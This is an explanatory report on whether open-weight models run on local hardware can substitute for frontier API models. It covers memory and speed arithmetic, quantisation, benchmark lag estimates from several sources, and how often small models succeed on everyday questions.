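# Can locally run open-weight models replace frontier API models in routine work, and how is reliance on frontier models checked?

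## Running a model yourself, and what would count as a substitute

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next fragment and appending it. Chatbots, coding assistants and document summarisers all work this way. The companies with the strongest models sell access to them online and keep the models on their own servers. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. These downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, but much everyday work may not need the best. Whether they can take over that work depends on their quality, the user's hardware and what "take over" means.

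### Weights, tokens and who runs the model

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts text well. These numbers, called parameters or weights, make up most of the trained model. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model, copy it or train it further. A label such as "27B" means that the model has 27 billion parameters. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word according to *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026). Speed and price are usually measured in tokens.

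A user who reaches a model through an API (application programming interface) doesn't have access to its weights. The user's software sends text over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return an answer, and the provider charges per token. The provider can retire the model, change it or refuse a customer. A model file on the user's own disk stays available and unchanged, which also means it doesn't improve.

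Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, now sells access to a closed flagship model and releases the weights of a smaller one. Stan (2026) reported on 16 November, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, that the new 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship costs $1.50 per million input tokens and that Alibaba is not releasing its weights, as it did for earlier Qwen flagships. At the start of December, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), the licence lets anyone download the model, modify it and sell products built on it, and the common tools for running models locally already support it.

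"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences also vary. GLM-5.2, a very large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the permissive MIT licence (Newkirk, *GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai's download page for the model's successor, *GLM-5.3*, lists the company's own licence.

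Some open-weight models are too large to run at home. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka calls GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model of its moment but too large for consumer hardware, and he recommends renting it from a hosting service. A person who rents it no longer depends on a closed developer and could move to another host that serves the same weights, but still sends every prompt to someone else's server. Arguments about whether open models can replace paid services go wrong because they often use benchmark scores from models like GLM-5.2 while assuming a laptop that can hold only a model a twentieth of the size.

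### How much memory the weights take

The size of a model in memory follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, so it should take 753 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,506 GB, and Newkirk reports that the actual download is 1.51 terabytes. Almost no one has that much memory in one machine. The usual remedy is quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would need about 377 GB, and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the 35-billion-parameter model that Raschka uses for local coding, would need 17.5 GB.

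Real files are larger. Raschka gives about 22 GB for the Qwen3.6 download. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) cites NVIDIA's figure of about 464 GB for a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, which has the same 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2. Dividing each file's size by its model's parameter count gives about 5 bits per weight.

Part of the excess comes from storing scales. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so the file also stores a scale for each small block of weights, which sets the spacing between those values. Qwen4, for example, has a lookup table of word pairs and triples, which Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*, puts at roughly 20.5 billion parameters. In the 4-bit version that InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* tested, this table is a separate file of 11.52 GB, or 4.5 bits per parameter, of which 4 bits hold the value and half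 a bit is its share of the scale. The rest of the excess comes mostly from mixed precision, in which the people who prepare these files keep the most sensitive layers at 8 bits or more and compress the others more heavily.

The lookup table also makes Qwen4 a bigger download than its name suggests, because the "35B" doesn't include the table. The 4-bit files total 35.18 GB, compared with 22.13 GB for Qwen3.6 in the same format. But the table doesn't have to be in fast memory. InsiderLLM tried keeping it in ordinary RAM and reading it from a solid-state drive, and the speed was almost the same. The remaining 23.66 GB fit on a 24 GB graphics card.

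| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Memory for weights at about 4 bits | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (Raschka) | 35B (3B) | 22 GB | A 24 GB graphics card with a short context, or a computer with 30 to 40 GB of memory |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (InsiderLLM) | 35B plus a 20B table (3B) | 24 GB, plus 11.5 GB that can stay on disk | The same machines |
| GLM-5.3 (overfeed.news) | 753B (40B) | 464 GB | A server, or two linked workstations |

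Some models need more memory than a typical home computer has but can run without a server. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that prepares quantised models, describes a model with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits it needs 162 to 210 GB of memory, several times what either of the small Qwen models needs. At 3 bits it barely fits in a 128 GB machine. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that fits more easily on the same class of hardware.

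At the top end, NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains how to split GLM-5.3 across two DGX Stations, the company's workstations built for AI. Self-hosting is easier for a company with a multi-GPU server. Yoneda (2026), in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, reports meeting every response-time target for 90 users of GLM-5.1 on one eight-GPU machine. Running a model on such a server is also self-hosting, but it is very different from running one on a developer's laptop.

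Mozilla compared the best model that fits each class of hardware on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. In September 2026, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best model for a single GPU scored twenty-three points below it.

Quantisation lowers performance further, and published scores usually don't reflect this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that the index tests full-precision models on hosted servers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy of a conventional model scores one to three points lower. Heavier compression reduces performance more. By Unsloth's own measure, the 3-bit GLM-5.3-Flash keeps 87% accuracy and the 1-bit version 71%, where accuracy is apparently how often the compressed model picks the same next token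 as the original. A user who downloads a compressed model because of its benchmark score is therefore running a model that differs slightly from the one tested, or substantially if it is the 1-bit version.

### What a long context adds

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and its own answer. Coding work fills it quickly because every file the model reads and every error message it receives takes up space. Qwen4's window is 1,048,576 tokens, but the computer running the model may not have enough memory to use all of it.

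To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the software keeps intermediate results for all earlier ones. This store is the key-value cache, and in the standard design it grows in proportion to the text:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.33 MB of memory, so a context of 64,000 tokens takes 21 GB on top of the weights. Newer models need far less memory per token. In Qwen3.6, only some layers keep a cache that grows with the context. RigBase's *Apple M5 Pro 20-core 64GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026), an entry in a database of home hardware tests, lists peak memory of 32.6 to 36.9 GB for a 6-bit copy over contexts from 8,000 to 195,000 tokens. That is roughly 0.02 MB per token, about a fourteenth of the Llama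 figure.

Even when a model fits on a card, the memory left for the cache limits how much text it can handle. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes Microsoft's local version of Qwen3.8-27B, which takes about 18 GB at 4 bits. A 24 GB card then has room for 64,000 tokens of context, and the full 262,000 needs a card with 32 GB or more.

### Why memory bandwidth sets the speed

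To produce one token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that takes part in the calculation. The arithmetic itself is quick by comparison. Bartlett's home graphics card reads a prompt at 1,540 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model but writes at only 44, because one pass over the weights can handle many prompt tokens together, while each new token needs a pass of its own. That gives a ceiling:

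tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

A conventional, or dense, model reads all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses a few at a time. According to Faisal, Qwen4 sends each token through 8 of 256 experts plus one that every token shares. The "A3B" in its name stands for about 3 billion active parameters. This design saves time but doesn't reduce the memory needed, since all 35 billion parameters must remain available in case the next token goes to different experts.

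*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) measured both kinds of model on the same hardware. Apple's M4 Pro chip can read 273 GB a second from memory. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has to read about 40 GB per token, so its maximum speed is 273 ÷ 40, or 6.8 tokens a second. The measured speed was 5.1. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B is larger in total but has only 3 billion active parameters, so at the same compression it reads about 1.7 GB per token, and its maximum is about 160 tokens a second. It ran at 52.3, about ten times as fast as the dense model.

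Bandwidth clearly did not limit the chip's speed on the mixture-of-experts model. An Apple M3 Ultra, with three times the bandwidth, ran the dense model two and a half times as fast but the mixture-of-experts model slightly slower. Javat and Kazakov suspect that delays in fetching scattered experts across the M3 Ultra's two joined chips slowed it down. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on speed, but predicts actual speed well only for dense models.

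A model runs much more slowly when it is too big for the graphics card and part of it spills into ordinary memory. On NVIDIA's 32 GB RTX 5090, Javat and Kazakov got 46.5 tokens a second from the 70-billion-parameter model compressed to about 3 bits, which fitted on the card, and 2.3 from a 4-bit copy with a quarter of it outside the card. They describe this as a wall. The slowdown looks more gradual for newer mixture-of-experts models, where which parts spill matters as much as how many. InsiderLLM ran Qwen4 on an old 12 GB card by moving only the experts of 24 layers into ordinary memory, and still got 33.7 tokens a second.

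Long contexts slow models down too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that speed drops by 30 to 50% past 10,000 tokens on recent Apple laptops. Some software recovers part of the loss by having a small, fast model draft several tokens for the main model to check in one pass. Microsoft relies on this technique for Qwen3.8, but InsiderLLM found that Qwen4's built-in version made the model slower on a 24 GB card.

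Small local models are now fast enough for most purposes, so speed is seldom the only reason one falls short as a substitute. Raschka measured about 40 tokens a second for Qwen3.6 on a recent Mac Mini and 30 on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from NVIDIA. He considers anything above 20 to 30 reasonable for coding, and about equal to what he gets from GPT-5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting.

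### The program around the model

A model only produces text. To do coding work, it needs a harness, a program that passes it the contents of files, carries out the edits and commands it proposes, and feeds back the results. Raschka compares the model to an engine and the harness to the environment in which it can do useful work. Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI, can both run with a local model instead of their makers' own models.

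The choice of harness complicates comparisons between models. Raschka cites an NVIDIA paper in which a small Qwen model coded best in Qwen-Code, the harness made by the model's own developer. Testing a local model in a rival's harness may therefore understate its ability, but if each model is tested in the harness that suits it best, the results reflect the harness as well as the model. The harness also affects privacy. According to an audit that Raschka had an AI model carry out, Qwen-Code could send usage data to Alibaba's servers even with a local model, unless the user turned this off. He adds that Codex and Claude Code have similar defaults.

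### Three standards for a substitute

Suppose a developer moves a function from one file to another, and a test then fails with an import error because two other files still import the function from its old location. Fixing this takes two changed lines. Raschka included a similar case in a five-question test of whether models choose the right next step. Qwen3.6 passed three of the five questions. On the import error, it asked for clarification when it should have opened the relevant file.

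Suppose the developer gives this job to two models. A frontier model reached through an API reads the files, fixes both lines, and finds the same fault in an old maintenance script that no test covers. The local model asks which file the developer means and, once told, fixes the two lines, and the tests pass.

The local model is no substitute by the standard of *parity*, meaning equal quality on the same task, because it needed help and missed the script. Most benchmark comparisons measure parity, which matters because users often can't tell in advance which jobs will be hard, and a model that is better across the board protects them if they guess wrong. But parity is an odd requirement for routine work, because if two models both fix the error, it hardly matters that one could also have redesigned the whole program.

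*Sufficiency* means only that the result meets the task's requirement. The local model meets it if the tests only have to pass, but not if the maintenance script has to run the payroll at the end of the month, and the developer may not learn of the failure until then. Most people mean sufficiency when they say a local model is "good enough". Its weakness is that somebody has to set the requirement, and the easiest one to set is whatever the available tests check.

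*Cost equivalence* counts everything spent to reach an acceptable result, including the time people spend asking, waiting and checking. By this measure, a local model that is sufficient can still cost more than an API model. In an invented but plausible example, the developer's time costs a dollar a minute. The API model charges 20 cents, the price of twelve seconds of that time, and the developer reviews its work for two minutes, for a total of $2.20. The local model costs next to nothing in electricity, but the developer spends a minute answering its question and three minutes checking its fix, which the developer trusts less, for a total of about $4.

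A user can also try the local model first and redo any failed job with the API model. Let *a* be the full cost of one local attempt, including checking, *p* the chance that the result is acceptable, and *F* the full cost of doing the job with the API model. The average cost is then *a* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which is less than *F* only when *a* < *pF*. Five questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but if Raschka's three out of five held up, the local attempt would have to cost less than 0.6 × $2.20 = $1.32, or about 80 seconds of the developer's time. At a 95% success rate, the limit would be just over two minutes. The four minutes in the example exceed both limits.

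The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. For both models, undetected mistakes add a cost equal to their likelihood times the damage they do, which is the hardest term to estimate. The other numbers can vary widely. Long coding sessions on an API can cost dollars rather than cents, so avoiding that bill can cover more human time. If a program does the checking instead of a person, as when a test suite runs overnight on a batch of small repairs, *a* falls close to zero. A local model that fails two times in five can then be cheaper, provided the tests reliably catch its failures.

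## How many months open-weight models trail on benchmarks

Published comparisons more often report a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a level of performance after a closed model reaches it, than how often a local model will succeed on a given job. Someone who plans to try a local model first needs the success rate. For the strongest open-weight models, estimates of the lag from 2026 run from about five weeks to ten months. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests, and some from the rules for counting. Models that fit on one graphics card are further behind, probably by ten months or so.

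### Reading a lag off a chart

The simplest method needs only scores and release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day and drops only when somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

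Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had been at that level since June, so Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on the date of Raschka's chart.

The lag also depends on which event marks its end. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Moonshot was already offering the model through its API. Measured to that date, the lag was only 52 days, but nobody outside Moonshot could run the model yet.

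Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index for this chart instead of the company's Intelligence Index, because the Intelligence Index's tests change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the top Intelligence Index score of 60 in April. In October, according to Willison, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 53. Plotting those two scores together would make the frontier appear to move backward. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory.

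Item response theory comes from the study of exams. If many students each answer some of the questions, a statistician can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and uses the simplest version:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Because all the results go into one fit, two models' scores can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models' results link those benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this kind of framework for linking old benchmarks, which recent models have mastered, to newer and harder ones.

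### Epoch's four months, or six

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with a model's ability.

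For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it bootstrapped its benchmark scores, resampling them at random many times and refitting the whole index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous, since a model can be behind in 95% of refits and still pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

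Kimi K2.6 illustrates the difference. Its weights came out on 20 April, and its ECI of 151.6 lies between those of GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). By best estimates, it had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on 18 November 2025. The lag was therefore about five months at release and over six by the end of Epoch's window. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than two points ahead, and the uncertainty on each score spans about ten points. Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a later leader, which would shorten the lag.

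Epoch also measured the gap in points, without any catching-up rule, and found an average of 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which it compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, which seems hard to reconcile with a four-month lag. The difference arises partly because the catching-up rule is generous and partly because Epoch counts the lag from the last day on which a level was good enough to lead. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, but closed models didn't clearly surpass it until November, so the lag excludes those three months.

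It is harder to say what 8 points are worth in practice, because the scale is arbitrary and Epoch AI warns that a single score means nothing by itself. According to Epoch AI, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete when the index launched. If that still held, 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

### The same model on different tests

Comparing lag estimates for the same model shows most clearly how much the choice of tests matters. In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's lag on both the Intelligence Index and the ECI in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese model, is included in both CAISI's evaluation and yaroslavvb's chart of Intelligence Index lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

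| Model | Tests | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report (CAISI) | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own suite (CAISI) | about 8 |

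The counting rules account for some of this. Kimi K3's figures are ranges because no earlier closed model had exactly its score, so scaling01 gives one figure for the nearest closed model above it and one for the nearest below. CAISI describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5 and counts eight months from GPT-5's release. Epoch's rule would give about five months if GPT-5's level remained the best available until November, as Epoch's scores suggest. But CAISI's figure also comes from trend lines fitted through many models. Counting the same way, from a matched model's release, gives only two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, so the difference between two and eight months comes mostly from the choice of tests.

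scaling01 objects to the Intelligence Index on the grounds that its makers chose the weights by hand, that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of it, and that it ignores how difficult each benchmark is. The ECI estimates difficulty from the data and covers a wider range of abilities. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. For general ability scaling01 clearly prefers the ECI. But the same essay describes the Intelligence Index as a reasonable measure of everyday usefulness, and someone who wants a model for small edits and summaries has little reason to care about research mathematics. The shorter lag may be the more relevant one for routine work, if the scores behind it are honest.

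Trends over time depend just as much on the choice of tests. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't believe this projection, and repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures. The average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka's chart showed the best open-weight model three months behind. Raschka used a different index, so this doesn't strictly refute the projection, but it does count against extrapolating from the trend.

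In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the single long trend, arguing that benchmarks go out of date and each period needs its own. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed leader of each. They find that this time halved from one era to the next. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in the second era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third. However, three eras give only two halvings, and the second depends on which model is counted as the first leader of the third era. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests.

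### Public tests and private ones

Many benchmarks' questions are public, so a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data. A developer can also train on close imitations. Both are harder with private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so each of those crossings counted as a lag of 4.3 months. The estimates are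 based on about 110 crossings. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The proposed explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder towards public tests. Epoch has noticed the same pattern and also considers this explanation plausible. If so, public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag on real work could be longer still, because developers also train on the general kinds of task that both public and private benchmarks favour, and large companies with closed models see more of what paying customers do.

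One early case supports this. Cloutier and colleagues found that a revised DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025 on the best-known tests of the period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) compared the same models on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model, including the revised R1, had caught up with it there.

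Honest mistakes by hosting companies could explain at least part of the private gap. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own APIs and use other companies that host the open weights and promise not to store anything. These hosts sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which can make its answers slightly worse without anyone noticing. That would lower open-weight scores mainly on private tests. CAISI's evaluation helps test this explanation because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. It had also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. The model still did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract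 puzzles, it scored 46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5.

The check is incomplete, because reproducing a score on science questions wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions with tools. Still, faulty hosting seems unlikely to account for most of an eight-month lag. Ceilings on the easier public tests don't explain the lag either, at least in software engineering, where GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times DeepSeek's on a public benchmark and 4.5 times on one that CAISI built and kept private.

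Other biases in the 17-benchmark analysis lengthen the measured lag on private benchmarks. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and earlier closed models may have been exposed to ARC-AGI questions through their APIs. Benchmark operators test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. The private tests also include more reasoning puzzles, so they differ from the public ones in content as well as secrecy. The difference between the public lag of 4 to 6 months and the private lag of 8 to 10 months is probably real but somewhat exaggerated.

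Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a newer benchmark, from September 2026, on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed on this test too, by about seven months. For hacking skills, Epoch puts the gap at six to seven months, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven.

### Looking back and looking forward

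All these figures look backward from an open-weight model to the closed model it has matched. A company planning to leave its API provider may want to know the opposite: when will an open-weight model match what the company pays for today? If progress on both sides followed straight lines, with closed models gaining *c* points a year, open-weight models gaining *w*, and a gap of *G* points between them now, then

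backward-looking lag = *G* ÷ *c*, and forward-looking lag = *G* ÷ *w*

The time open-weight models will need to reach today's closed-model scores equals their current lag only if both groups improve at the same speed. If closed models are improving faster, it will take longer.

scaling01 made such a forecast in July. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had launched on 7 April for a limited programme and whose ECI scaling01 estimated at 161. On the overall trend, Chinese open-weight models would match it in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, against a backward-looking lag of about five. The trend for Moonshot alone gave late December 2026, with 7 November at the early end of the 90% interval.

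Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights three days before that early date. On Raschka's index, the model is level with Claude Fable 5.1 and above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considered nearly as strong as Mythos Preview. If the ECI eventually ranks it similarly, Moonshot will have beaten the forecast. The ECI may rank it lower, since it showed a longer lag for Kimi K3 than either Artificial Analysis index did.

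Lags in either direction are also measured from public releases, but companies often have stronger models before they sell them. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days for the step from Mythos to Fable 5, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February. Published lags are therefore too short for judging which companies or countries lead in research, though this makes no difference to someone choosing between available models.

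### The lag on one graphics card

None of this applies directly to a home computer. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, those take up 1,400 GB, nearly sixty times the memory of a 24 GB graphics card.

The best-known estimate for smaller machines is more than a year old. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It limited the small models to 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090, then fitted one trend line to the best of them and another to the best models of any size. On average, the small models trailed by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of exam-style questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures based on users' preferences, where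 people compare two answers and vote for the better one. However, small models were improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena.

That estimate assumed a context of 8,000 tokens, far less than a coding session needs. Epoch acknowledged that longer contexts would leave room only for smaller models, and that small models were more likely to have been tuned to particular benchmarks. But Epoch also required every weight to fit on the card, which is no longer necessary with newer mixture-of-experts models.

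Epoch's May 2026 scores allow a rough update. They include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch identifies as a hosted 35B-A3B model, the same size as the small Qwen models that people run at home. It appeared on 25 February 2026 with an ECI of 144.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still below that level a year earlier, at 142.0, but OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April 2025, with 147.3. That gives a lag of about ten months, in the upper part of the earlier range. One model is weak evidence, and the uncertainty in its score is consistent with a lag of anywhere from about three months to more than a year.

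In Epoch's table, Qwen 3.5 Flash was 3.3 points behind Kimi K2.5, the best large open-weight model at the time, and almost 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model. By this measure, most of the gap between a home user's model and the best closed model came from the difference between open and closed models, and comparatively little came from the size of the machine. Mozilla's September comparison suggests that machine size matters more, since the best single-card model scored 13 points below the best single-server model on the Intelligence Index.

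A laptop with more memory can run better models, but they still trail the leading ones. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open-weight model that would run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. At about the later date, the leading closed model scored 60 and the best open-weight models of any size scored 54. The score of 47 is for DeepSeek V4 Flash at full precision, but the laptop can hold only a heavily compressed copy.

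Even enthusiasts expect a gap to remain. Ahmad Osman predicted that a 32 GB gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative, according to a summary of his talk by AI Engineer (2026). GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, according to yaroslavvb. The gaming card would therefore trail the closed model it matched by about 21 months, roughly twice the lag that Epoch's scores imply for early 2026.

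### From months to a particular task

The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability. On Raschka's index, the top score among closed models took 84 days to rise 14 points, from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. It then rose another 31 points in at most 93 days. Someone who stayed three months behind throughout would have trailed by at least twice as many points at the end of the second period as at the end of the first.

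DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag behind GPT-5.5 leaves it nearly as good on easy, checkable tasks but close to useless on hard ones. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 99.9% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should still solve it 98.8% of the time.

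This calculation assumes that a single number can measure a model's ability, so every task would rank the models in the same order. Dborin's results show that this assumption can fail badly, because open-weight models were almost level with frontier models in coding but fell further behind in other skills. Cloutier and colleagues found Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic built around it.

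Local models can also improve abruptly on a single task. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) tried local models on one small coding-agent test. Three models from a few months earlier failed every attempt. In April, two new ones, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, each succeeded in 90% of attempts, within the 80 to 100% range of the API models in the same comparison. Local models became competitive on that test within four months, which an average lag of ten months would not have predicted.

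## Everyday questions and office tasks given to small local models

The largest attempt to measure how often local models succeed at everyday questions is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI. It tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions and reported that 88.7% of the questions could be answered by at least one of them. The best single model answered about 71%.

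### What counted as a success

Every question in the study is one message that gets one reply. Half a million are prompts people typed into ChatGPT, taken from the public WildChat collection. Another half million come from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions on mathematics, physics and other technical subjects. The rest are multiple-choice exam questions, 12,000 from MMLU Pro and 26,500 at graduate level from SuperGPQA. The models date from October 2025 or earlier and have at most 20 billion active parameters. The researchers ran them on eight accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, ranging from one in an Apple desktop to data-centre hardware.

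On the exam questions, a model succeeded if it picked the option in the answer key. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a judge model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Judge models have biases, and the paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix but Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

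A success on a chat prompt means that a judge found the reply at least as good as that of a large open-weight model from 2025. Among closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 89.5% of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.1% and GPT-5 on 81.9%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded on 89.2%. By this measure, the best local model matched the closed models of autumn 2025 in ordinary chat. But the test may not distinguish strong models well, since GPT-5 clearly beat GPT-OSS-120B on all three of the other question sets.

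Almost half the prompts in these chats concerned arts, entertainment and media, and only 1.4%, about 7,000, fell under office and administrative support. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 88.5% of the office prompts and 89.3% of those about business and finance. Short office requests seem no harder for it than other chat.

### How 71% becomes 88.7%

GPT-OSS-120B's overall score of 71.4% is a plain average of its scores on the four sets: 88.9% on chat, 64.9% on NaturalReasoning, 80.4% on MMLU Pro and 51.5% on SuperGPQA. (The chat score differs slightly between the paper's tables.) MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, the two exam sets, count for half of that average but contain less than 4% of the questions. Weighted by the number of questions, the score would be about 76%. A particular person's results might be far from either average, ranging from 89% for someone who asks only chat questions to about half for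 someone who asks only graduate-level technical ones.

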